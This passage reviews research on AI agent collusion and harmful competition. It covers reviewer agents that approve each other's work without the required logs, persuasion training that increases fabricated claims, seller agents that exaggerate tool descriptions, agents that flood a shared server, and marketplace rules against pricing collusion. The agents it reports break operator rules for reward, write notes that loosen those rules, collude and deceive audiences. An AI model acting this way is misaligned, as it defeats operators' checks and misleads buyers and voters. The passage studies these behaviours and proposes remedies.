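In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), two agents work through ten episodes together. In each episode, both get a separate task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and then accept or reject each other's answer. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log, a record of every tool the other used and what came back. Luo, Fu and colleagues, who reused the environment in *PROVE* (2026), explain that the agents can't send complete logs, because a log typically runs to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters and each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters. The rule therefore requires both agents to reject.

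The reward favours breaking the rule. Both agents get 10 points for each verdict that correctly judges the work. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, the work was correct 87 per cent of the time, so blindly accepting it earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. If both agents accept, each gets 17.4 points an episode, compared with 2.6 if both follow the rule.

A ring of human reviewers needs repetition and memory because a reviewer gives something up by praising a partner's paper. Here each agent earns more reward by accepting, whatever the other does, and both receive the same total, like the sellers who pool their profits, so neither needs to threaten the other.

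In 93.6 per cent of the runs, across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once. Using a subset of the published runs, Luo and colleagues calculated that this happened in anywhere from 14 per cent of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 82 per cent.

The habit builds up over several episodes. An agent rejects work, learns that the work was fine, and writes a private note that loosens its rule. For example, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Among Qwen3.6 agents that had been rejecting, 64 per cent accepted in the episode after such a note, compared with 11 per cent after other notes.

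An agent's approval can be useless to the operator even when most of the work is good. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, an untrained Qwen3.6 approved work in 72.5 per cent of its verdicts and approved faulty work in 10.5 per cent, so about 14 per cent of what it approved was faulty. About 13 per cent of all the work was faulty, so its approval gave the operator no reason to think a piece of work was better than average.

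"Collusion" slightly overstates the coordination here, since each agent would benefit from accepting even if its partner never did. Some pairs do agree openly. A Gemini agent, for example, proposed "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". But in a later experiment by Cahyono, only 9 of 45 colluding pairs began with an explicit agreement. The evidence of rule-breaking is clearer than in the vending-machine games, where nobody had plainly forbidden cartels, because these agents had instructions to maximise their reward while complying with the rule on verdicts.

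### What stops it once it has started

Most of Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* is about whether such pairs stop when the operator intervenes. Cahyono used code tasks, two messages per agent instead of five, and three models. For each model, 15 pairs played until there had been two episodes in which both agents accepted. Cahyono then resumed each pair's saved history many times, with a different change each time. The table gives the percentage of the next four or five episodes in which both agents accepted.

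| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward ends, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward ends, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| One agent replaced, reward ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
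| All memory wiped, reward ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat deleted, reward ends | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Private notes deleted, reward ends | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reasons for verdicts deleted, reward ends | 26 | 99 | 100 |

In pairs that had never received a reward, the two agents never both accepted, so the reward starts the habit, but the habit can continue after the reward stops. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." The protocol actually required it to reject. With no points at stake, these agents lost nothing by continuing, so their persistence is less surprising than that of a cartel that keeps losing money.

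The agents were not just repeating their earlier verdicts. Cahyono also took histories from before the first joint acceptance, which were mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow acceptance on the basis of a summary. In 88 of 90 cases the agent's next verdict was to accept, even though agents with a record of accepting had kept to it.

When the reward had ended and a fresh agent replaced one of the pair, the newcomer always rejected, which is why that row shows zeros. The agent that stayed still accepted in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. Within five episodes, 13 of 15 Gemini pairs had accepted together two more times, compared with 4 of 15 pairs in which both agents were new. The same thing happened in 69 of 90 pairs that combined models from different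 companies. Cahyono contrasts this with collusion among Q-learning sellers. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) found that such collusion is fitted to one particular rival and is fragile against a new one. The agents approving each other's work had instead learned that a summary was good enough, which they could apply with any partner.

Wiping the memory of both agents worked every time, but deleting part of it had unpredictable results. GPT-6-Luna stopped when it lost the chat, while DeepSeek carried on whichever part Cahyono removed. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped accepting together by the fourth episode after the reward ended, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. With full memory, the same pairs still accepted together in 72 per cent of episodes up to ten episodes later.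 This suggests that the memory of earning points kept the habit going, and that recent practice without points was not enough.

These rates probably overstate how persistently agents collude in general, because Cahyono kept only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the task. In a pilot where five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases, telling them that the reward had ended cut joint acceptance to 1 episode in 25. The misconduct did not extend to lying to an auditor. When asked whether the complete log had arrived, colluding GPT-6-Luna agents gave truthful answers in all 60 cases, although each one lost the partner 10 points.

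### Why a repair worked and a penalty did not

Cahyono's penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the log, which should have been enough to deter it. If the work is correct 87 per cent of the time and the other agent accepts, an agent now averages 7.4 points by accepting and 10 by rejecting. But the pair still does better if both accept (7.4 each) than if both reject (2.6 each), so the penalty creates a prisoner's dilemma between agents whose interests had not conflicted before.

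It was also hard for the agents to discover that rejecting now earned more points. After a joint acceptance of good work, each still received 10 points instead of 20, with no explanation. To learn more, an agent had to try a rejection, and its memory was full of rejections marked as wrong. The runs lasted only four episodes after the penalty began. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell from 83 to 66 per cent, but it fell in only 6 of the model's 15 histories, which could easily be chance. When the same 10-point penalty came with a message naming the broken rule, its rate fell in all 15.

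A penalty for approving *faulty* work has a different weakness, which is that it has to grow as the agents get better at their tasks. Luo and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus an extra penalty for accepting bad work. If the work is correct with probability p, the extra penalty has to exceed (4p − 2)/(1 − p) before an agent without evidence does better by rejecting it than by accepting it. This threshold is about 11 when p is 87 per cent, 36 at 95 per cent and 196 at 99 per cent.

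Cahyono repaired the rule by telling the agents that the character limit no longer applied and they could now send complete logs. For three episodes, one agent's work contained a planted fault. Colluding agents accepted 0 of 45 faulty pieces with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek, and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none.

An agent that can read the log can give a verdict that both follows the rule and earns the reward. Reading the log correctly earns 10 points, compared with 8.7 for accepting work blindly. Under the penalty, the agent still had to choose between breaking the rule and rejecting work that was usually good. Providing the log did not require the agent to give up its belief that a summary was enough, because it no longer had to rely on one.

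Cahyono did not have colluding agents judge the same planted faults through the old channel, so nobody knows how many they would have caught anyway. The test settings also suggest that a script delivered the faulty agent's log, which leaves out the possibility that an agent fails to send it. Luo and colleagues observed this failure when they let Qwen3.6 agents send full-length logs from the start. The complete log reached the reviewer only half the time, and acceptances without it made up 47.5 per cent of verdicts, or 35 per cent under a check that ignores formatting. A wider channel alone may therefore not get the evidence to the reviewer.

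### Paying for planted errors

An operator can also change what it rewards. Suppose two agents each submit 100 pieces of work a week and check the other's. The operator gives both agents 1 point whenever a piece passes. Ten of each agent's pieces contain an error, and each careful check takes 0.2 points off the checker's reward. If both approve everything unread, each earns 200 points, 100 for its own work and 100 for the other's. If both check carefully, each earns 90 + 90 − 20 = 160.

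Now the operator secretly replaces five good pieces in every hundred with faulty ones and gives a bonus for each planted piece the checker rejects. Planted pieces that pass earn the usual points, so they don't stand out. The table shows one agent's weekly points.

| Bonus | Neither checks | Only this agent checks | Only the other checks | Both check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 200 | 170 | 190 | 160 |
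| 8 points | 200 | 205 | 185 | 190 |
| 12 points | 200 | 225 | 185 | 210 |

At a bonus of 8, checking earns an agent 5 more points whatever the other does. But both do better if neither checks, so the operator has recreated the problem the two sellers faced at a price of 15. An agent that starts checking gains 5 points this week and loses 10 in every later week if the other responds by checking too. Agents that see each other's verdicts can therefore keep approving everything if their discount factor is at least 1/3. The pair does better by checking only if the bonus is above 10.

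Planted errors have a precedent in TrueBit, a system that lets blockchains outsource large computations. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (Koch and Reitwießner, 2018) explains that the system forces errors at random to give people a reason to check. Otherwise, when hardly anyone cheats, a checker has too little to gain from careful work, a problem Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) call the Verifier's Dilemma. With planted errors, there is always something to find, and the operator already knows the right answer.

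The scheme is weak because each worker knows which pieces it did not write and can tip off its partner. The partner can then reject the five planted pieces and approve the other 95 unread. With a bonus of 12, each agent would earn 95 + 95 + 60 = 250 points, more than it could earn honestly, and a larger bonus would make the tip more valuable. This worry is realistic, because Anderson reports that AI agents in company tests in 2026 also pooled information they were meant to find separately. The operator would have to hide the swaps from the workers too, or make tip-offs risky, as authorities do in markets with fines and rewards for reporting.

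Luo and colleagues reward the evidence behind a verdict instead of planting errors. During training, an agent gets 1 for a correct verdict based on the complete log and −1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it gets 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the work is good. After 192 training runs, both Qwen3.6 agents accepted in 1 per cent of episodes, down from 65 per cent, and they solved about as many of their own tasks as before. The agents were still told after most rejections that they had been wrong. A trained agent also rarely accepted without the log when its partner was untrained, doing so in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts.

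The researchers trained and tested the agents in a single environment, and the method works only where software can confirm that the evidence, such as a log or a set of passed tests, arrived. It would not help a conference reviewer, who has to judge whether the evidence in a paper is good.

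## Competition that lowers honesty, quality or shared capacity

Agents that approve each other's work compete too little, but agents can also compete so hard on whatever earns a score that they neglect everything else. Unlike an ordinary price war, such a race can destroy value. Sellers that compete for attention may stop telling the truth, and those that compete to answer first may do worse work. Agents that compete for a shared machine can leave it with hardly any time for useful work.

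### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win sales, votes and likes. Each model wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. It wrote two messages for each source, and GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who commented on both messages and chose one.

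The researchers compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning discards the less popular message and trains the model on the more popular one, including the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict each person's comments, which can identify the phrase that persuaded them. Neither method penalizes the model for a false claim, because the simulated customers never receive the product.

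El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no gain. GPT-4o checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation, and the speeches and posts for figures that were not in the source. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
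| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Flagged messages became more common in every row except the last. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Populist language in speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts also increased for both models.

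The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that gave Llama the 6.3 per cent gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent. The largest figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

### How much the simulated audiences show

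The 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three scorings. In the other two, the rate was 2.54 per cent both before and after text-feedback training. Qwen's social media result is much better supported, since in every scoring the rate was at most 1.8 per cent before training and at least 4.7 per cent after.

A bigger problem is that deception cannot explain most of the success. Llama's pitches won about 6 percentage points more often after training, while the share containing misrepresentations rose by 0.3 points. Unless the check missed a lot of vaguer exaggeration, most of the gain came from more appealing pitches. In that case, a seller could delete the few false claims and keep nearly all of its extra sales, so the result is weak evidence of a race to the bottom, in which honest sellers can't keep up.

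The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misrepresentation still rose by 18 per cent and populist language by 19 per cent. Unsupported figures in speeches did not rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Real people also preferred Llama's pitches after training to its pitches before, in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), which is very close to the simulated result. The choices came from only 38 people judging 49 products, so they are less independent than the statistical test assumed. At a rate of 2.6 per cent, only about one of the 49 pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. The test therefore shows that the pitches' appeal carries over to people, but it gives little evidence about whether deception does. El and Zou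 accept that real customers could use outside knowledge to penalise false claims. They also argue that a simulated audience becomes realistic once AI agents do the shopping.

### Do other experiments agree?

Other training experiments give mixed support. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey. The reward was almost entirely the change in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. When that belief started at 10 per cent, the models went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six within 100 training steps. The models had no rival, so rewarding persuasion was enough to produce the fabrications. False claims did seem to help here, since they were among the tactics most strongly associated with changing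 the juror's mind, although honest logical argument also worked. By contrast, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of the same training method.

The best evidence of an actual race comes from an experiment in which no model was trained. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the descriptions of twenty real software tools over 19 rounds. Ten of the tools promised Amazon data and ten promised Instagram data. Each seller agent saw its own tool's real output, every current description, and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only goal was to get its tool chosen more often. The buyers, also AI agents, saw only the descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which choices would succeed.

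All five seller models came to write descriptions that overstated what their tools did. Four of them exaggerated only mildly, and in 11 of their 16 markets buyers did better than with the original descriptions, because the longer lists of features helped them tell the good tools apart. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the features in a description were missing from the output that the seller had seen. Sellers copied the most popular descriptions until all the tools sounded alike, and buyers mostly chose whichever was listed first. Buyers' success rate on Amazon questions fell from 89 per cent to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent expected from choosing at random. The best Amazon tool's share of the choices fell from about 63 per cent to 11 per cent, so having a good product no longer protected a seller. All five models had the same instruction and faced the same competition,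 so how far the race to the bottom went depended on the model.

### When the first offer wins

A buyer that doesn't compare offers gives sellers a reason to reply quickly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulates a market where AI assistants order meals or hire contractors, and other agents reply for the businesses. The assistants accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third.

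Speed brings a large advantage even in the mildest case, the contractor market, where GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. A business that slipped from first place to third because it spent longer preparing a better offer would lose 78 per cent of its sales. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first usually brings a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and warn that businesses would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell.

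That race is still a prediction, because the businesses in the simulation did not learn or adapt. Taking the first offer is also harmless when the offers are equally good. A test that increased the assistants' search results from 3 businesses to 100 gives better evidence of harm. Customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers, but the extra information may have confused the assistants instead.

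### A queue with no time for jobs

In the job-queue test that Anthropic described in August 2026, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs, about one per 20,500 requests. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted at a lower request rate, so the size of the loss is unknown.

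Requests can crowd out work. For example, ten agents might share a server with 1,000 units of computing time a minute. Reading a request takes 1 unit, even if the server rejects it, and running a job takes 10. There are always more jobs waiting than the server can run, and it picks among the requests at random, so an agent that sends a fifth of the requests gets a fifth of the jobs. With R requests a minute, the server has time for (1,000 − R)/10 jobs.

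| Requests from agent A | Requests from each other agent | Jobs for A | Jobs for each other agent | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| 20 | 10 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 89 |
| 210 | 10 | 49 | 2.3 | 70 |
| 90 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.2 | 2 | 18 |

Suppose ten agents share a server that completes fewer jobs as requests increase. If each agent sends 10 requests, the server runs 90 jobs. But while the others send 10, any one agent does best by sending 210. If every agent keeps adjusting to the rest, they can end up at 90 requests each, where none gains by changing its own number and the server runs only 10 jobs. An agent that went back to 10 requests alone would get almost nothing, although the total number of jobs completed would rise. Huang and colleagues describe a similar race among five service agents that request computing power from one server.

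If the agents value future rewards enough, they could keep to 10 requests, just as two patient sellers can keep their price high. If A floods, it gets 49 jobs once and then 1 a minute instead of 9. The threat of permanent flooding in return therefore deters A if its discount factor is at least 40/48, or about 0.83.

Language models can exhaust a shared resource even when patient, self-interested agents would preserve it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve that refills more slowly when it runs low. The agents preserved the reserve as long as demand stayed within its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, all three model families drained the reserve below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested agents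 with a discount factor of 0.95 would have sustained it. The models therefore seem to have been short-sighted, since competition did not force them to ruin the reserve.

### Why copies of one model make it worse

In the server example, the server still has time for 70 jobs if only one agent discovers flooding. If ten copies of a model make the same calculation at the same moment and each sends 210 requests, the server spends all its time reading them and runs no jobs. A mixed group would probably include some agents that were slower to discover flooding or unwilling to do it.

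Anthropic's agents behaved very similarly. When 30 of them started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". But similarity alone doesn't explain why the Claude agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected. Copies that always make the same choice either all cooperate or all defect, and they do better if they all cooperate, so an agent that recognised the similarity would have a reason to cooperate. These agents may have reasoned that defecting was better for them without considering that the others would reason the same way. Anthropic reports neither the payoffs nor a comparison with groups of different models, so it is hard to say how much the similarity contributed.

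How well a shared resource is used depends on whether agents act together. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents that reasoned alike made a resource swing between overuse and underuse. Suppose seven agents share two places and each tries to get in with a probability of 2/7, so average demand is two whether or not they decide independently. If they do decide independently, one or two of them try, and so get in without an overload, 58 per cent of the time. If they all make the same choice, either nobody tries or all seven do, so nobody ever gets in without an overload.

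Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied groups of seven agents sharing a resource with a limited number of places. When places were scarce, identical agents that flipped independent coins caused the fewest overloads, and identical agents that learned from their results caused the most, because they moved together. This comparison favors the coin-flippers because Johnson set their odds using the number of places, which the learning agents never saw. Mixing models is not a reliable fix, since groups of different models that learned also overloaded a scarce resource and did well only when there was plenty of room.

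### Making false claims cost something

The simplest remedy for dishonesty is to tell agents to be honest, but it works unevenly. In Tang and colleagues' market, adding one sentence was enough to make the Gemini sellers' exaggeration mild. Such an instruction was not enough for El and Zou's models, which had one from the start. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that competing merchant agents told to be honest still invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. A seller's owner can also leave the instruction out.

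Verifying claims doesn't depend on the owner's goodwill. Tang and colleagues suggest that a platform could accompany each seller's description with its own record of what the tool returns, though they did not test this. It only works when the platform can observe the product in use, and an online shop, for example, has no such record of whether a watch case is silicone.

For products like these, Yang and colleagues propose a penalty based on complaints. A seller loses reputation, and with it sales, by the amount

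c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075)

whenever its complaint rate D is above 7.5 per cent, an allowance for mistaken complaints. Here r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. A seller with complaints from 7 per cent of buyers loses nothing. At 17.5 per cent, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c and one with no reputation loses 0.1c. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller's claims. In simulations, merchants lied far less once lying cost them sales, provided that a reminder prompted them to reconsider whenever their score fell. A platform may not be able to make every merchant use the reminder, but the penalty still steers buyers away from the worst liars.

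Developers can also change the training. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a small number of clean examples and a penalty for misconduct. Training the models to recognise fabrications did not reliably help by itself.

### Waiting before choosing

To protect quality, a marketplace could collect offers until a deadline and then show them together in random order. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, but they found that when three identical businesses appeared in one list of search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among them. The models' bias therefore seems to come from the order in which offers arrive, which a deadline would hide. A deadline would help less if sellers had made all their offers sound the same, as the Gemini sellers did. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of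 booking agents, treats a model's preferences as meaningful only if the model first passes a check for order effects. Companies could apply the same check before they let an agent buy things.

A marketplace can also pay for quality directly. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses a design in which agents bid for each task. The highest bidder pays its bid, does the work and receives a reward based on the quality of the result, which someone has to measure. An agent that expects to do well can afford a higher bid, even if it replies slowly. In the worst case this design loses about 37 per cent of the possible benefit, but in simulations it often lost much less.

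### Quotas and request fees

The operator can protect shared capacity by limiting requests. In the server example, a quota of 10 per agent restores all 90 jobs. But the quota doesn't account for some agents having more urgent work than others, and an agent can evade it by opening a second account.

A fee for each request lets agents with urgent jobs send more, and they can't avoid it by opening second accounts. If a request costs 0.8 of what a job is worth, an agent's best choice is to send 10 requests when the others also send 10. Each agent then completes 9 jobs and pays fees equal to the value of 8, so it keeps the value of 1 job, no more than it had when the agents were flooding the server. The operator collects the fees, so the agents benefit only if it spends the money on something useful to them, such as a faster server.

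There is little evidence on real agents. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but its agents in the prisoner's dilemma could already talk to each other and still defected. Johnson's coin-flipping agents are better evidence for a limit set by the operator. Their odds gave each agent an equal share of the places on average, and they caused the fewest overloads when places were scarce, even though they exchanged no messages.

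## Marketplace rules that make collusion harder to sustain

In the two-seller market, a seller that cuts its price from 15 to 14 gains 150 in that round, then loses 200 in every later round once its rival has responded. An online marketplace such as Amazon can change both the gain and the loss without changing the sellers' software, because it decides which sellers shoppers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied two display rules that do this, first in theory and then on Q-learners. The figures below come from their 2020 working paper.

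### Showing only the cheapest sellers

The simpler rule shows shoppers only the sellers with the lowest prices. It would change nothing in the two-seller market, where every buyer already goes to the cheaper seller. But when products differ, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival normally keeps the customers who prefer its product. Under the rule it loses them too, so a price cut wins more business. With two sellers and one place on display, collusion at the monopoly price requires a discount factor of at least 1/2. Without the rule, the requirement in the market of Calvano and colleagues is about 0.4, and patient sellers easily meet either one.

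This rule gives shoppers less variety. In that market, hiding one of two equally priced products hurts a shopper as much as a price rise of 0.25 × ln 2, or 0.17. When Johnson and colleagues applied the rule to all shoppers, the Q-learners' average price fell by 7 per cent from 1.68, a drop of about 0.12. That didn't make up for the lost variety, so consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, fell by about 7 per cent. With much more similar products (0.05 instead of 0.25 in the demand formula), hiding one hurts a shopper only as much as a price rise of 0.03. Prices fell by about 0.14, and consumer surplus rose by 35 per cent.

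In theory, the rule helps shoppers when sellers compete, as long as it hides no more than about 63 per cent of the products. If the sellers collude perfectly, it hurts shoppers no matter how few products it hides.

### Protecting a seller that cut its price

The stronger rule shows most shoppers only the cheapest seller. That seller keeps its place in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed amount, called the advantage.

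Suppose the two-seller market has this rule with an advantage of 3. Both sellers charge 15 until seller A cuts its price to 14, wins the place and earns 400. Seller B would normally punish A by dropping to 11, but B must undercut A by more than 3, so shoppers still see only A. B could take the place by charging 10, but it would earn nothing at that price. A can prevent this by moving to 13 in the next round, because B would then have to sell below cost to take the place. A earns 400 once and 300 in every later round. Under collusion the two sellers share 500 a round, so at least one of them expects no more than 250 on average, and that seller gains by cutting its price no matter how patient it is.

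A smaller advantage leaves part of the punishment in place. With an advantage of a (1 or more), A's safe price is 10 + a, which earns 100a a round. Holding the price at 15 then requires

250/(1 − d) ≥ 400 + 100a × d/(1 − d), and so d ≥ 150/(400 − 100a).

| Advantage | Price-cutter earns today | Price-cutter earns in each later round | Discount factor needed to hold 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 50 | 0.43 |
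| 1 | 400 | 100 | at least 0.50 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | at least 0.75 |
| 3 | 400 | 300 | impossible |

The middle rows give minimums because the rule also makes the profits from collusion hard to share. The seller on display keeps its place by doing nothing, so it has to raise its price to give its partner a turn, and each time it has an incentive not to.

In the simulations, the rule cut prices in the market of Calvano and colleagues by up to 18 per cent, to about 1.38, below the ordinary competitive price of 1.47. Consumer surplus rose by 25 per cent. With the more similar products, consumer surplus rose by 75 per cent, although the price, at about 1.48, was still far above the competitive level of 1.10. These are the best results among versions that applied the rule to different shares of shoppers. A fairer test kept the share at 70 per cent and tried 10,000 combinations of learning settings.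 With the less similar products, the stronger rule helped shoppers in 68 per cent of combinations and the simpler rule in 13 per cent. With three sellers, the figures were 98 per cent and zero.

Applying the rule to every shopper removed much of the benefit. A seller without the place then sells nothing at almost any price it tries, so its table of estimates doesn't favour a lower price. Raising the advantage too far did similar damage, though in theory it should be harmless. When Johnson and colleagues let the programs see which seller held the place, the best gain in consumer surplus rose from 25 to 50 per cent. A platform that adopts such a rule should probably explain it to sellers.

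A large advantage can also keep out better competitors. Once the price in the example falls to 11, a newcomer has to charge 7 to win the place on display, even if its costs would let it sell profitably at 9. And because the rule depends only on price, a seller could win by making a worse product. The seller that skipped the safety test in the earlier example would win that place and keep it.

### Rules that the platform learns

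A platform can avoid hiding products by displaying every seller whose price is at or below a threshold. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find the threshold. In each training episode, two Q-learning sellers adapted to the platform's current rule for 50,000 rounds, during which the platform received no reward. The sellers then stopped learning for 30 rounds, and the platform's reward was the consumer surplus in those rounds. The platform therefore learned to choose rules by their effect on sellers that had already adapted. Platforms rewarded in every round, including while the sellers were still adapting, did no better than the protected place rule of Johnson and colleagues.

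With the delayed reward, consumer surplus came close to its maximum. Shoppers saw both sellers, and both charged the lowest profitable price available, about 1.24. This was probably easier because Brero and colleagues allowed only five prices, to save computing time. The next price up was about 1.53, so a threshold anywhere between the two left the sellers with a single profitable choice.

A fixed threshold acts as a price cap, and it fails when the platform misjudges costs. When the researchers raised the sellers' cost from 1 to 1.38, consumer surplus under the fixed threshold fell to zero. A threshold that varied with the sellers' current prices did better after the researchers trained it with random prices 40 per cent of the time. It let sellers with higher costs charge more and still limited collusion at the original cost. The Q-learners did not undermine this rule, but if the platform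 treats high prices as a sign of high costs, sellers that understand this have a reason to raise their prices together.

### Would a platform want lower prices?

Brero and colleagues rewarded their platform for consumer surplus, whereas real marketplaces mostly earn their money from fees. If a marketplace takes 10 per cent of sales in the two-seller example, it collects 150 a round when the price is 15 and 120 when it is 12. All hundred buyers buy at either price, so the lower price brings no extra sales to make up the difference. A marketplace that charged a fixed fee per unit would earn the same at both prices.

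Buyers usually respond to prices, so the platform has some reason to want lower prices. But in the markets Johnson and colleagues simulated, commission per shopper fell under both display rules, so the platform would earn more only if better deals attracted more shoppers. Under the stronger rule with the less similar products, each 1 per cent rise in consumer surplus would have to bring in 2 per cent more shoppers to keep total commissions from falling. If the platform charged a fee per unit instead, 0.27 per cent more shoppers would be enough.

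Whether a platform gains from breaking up a cartel also depends on sellers' costs. The *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023) shows that a platform paid by commission can gain when costs are high, because collusive prices are then above the level that maximises revenue. When costs are close to zero, as they might be for downloads, pushing prices down to cost leaves almost no revenue for the platform to share.

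So a platform on commission cannot be trusted to adopt these rules by itself, and there is evidence that platforms' interests can diverge from shoppers'. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that Amazon's Buy Box, which sets a shopper's default seller, heavily favours products that Amazon sells or ships. In simulations by Hickok (2024), a platform that recommended prices to sellers using pricing algorithms reduced consumer surplus by 31 per cent. In the simulations in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a platform and sellers, all Q-learners, learned to exploit shopping agents' biases together without any agreement. The sellers' manipulation helped consumers when the platform ranked products by quality but severely harmed them when it ranked products by the sellers' bids.

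A regulator that asked platforms to police collusion would therefore give them more power over sellers without giving them a reason to use it well. The regulator could instead require a particular display rule, but sellers would adapt to that too. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia (2025), in *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing*, find that a ranking that ignores what sellers charge elsewhere can promote sellers that distort their prices to boost sales on the platform.

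### When people set some of the prices

Collusion may also break down because some sellers never let software set their prices. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses a market of N sellers with no costs, in which the cheapest seller wins every customer and the monopoly price is 1. At first every seller uses an AI agent, and none can gain by changing its strategy. Such agents can use threats to keep the price at 1. Then a person, modelled as a no-regret learner (one that does about as well as the best fixed price), takes over one seller's pricing.

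In a large market, one person can be enough. Suppose each agent was earning an equal share of the monopoly profit, 1/N. Pricing by hand must earn no more than that, or the seller would not have been using its agent, so the other agents' threats must be harsh enough to hold the person to 1/N. Now consider any price p. If all the other sellers charged more than p in a fraction q of rounds, the person could have earned p × q by always charging p. A no-regret learner who earned only 1/N must have faced rivals for whom q was at most 1/(Np). Rivals can't charge high prices very often under that limit, and adding it up over all values of p caps the average price at

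(1 + ln N)/N.

The cap is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. It cannot be lowered, because the researchers also construct threats that keep the price this high. If profits are unequal, a similar cap applies when the person replaces an agent that earned no more than the median. It does not apply when the most profitable seller switches to manual pricing, which can leave the price close to 1.

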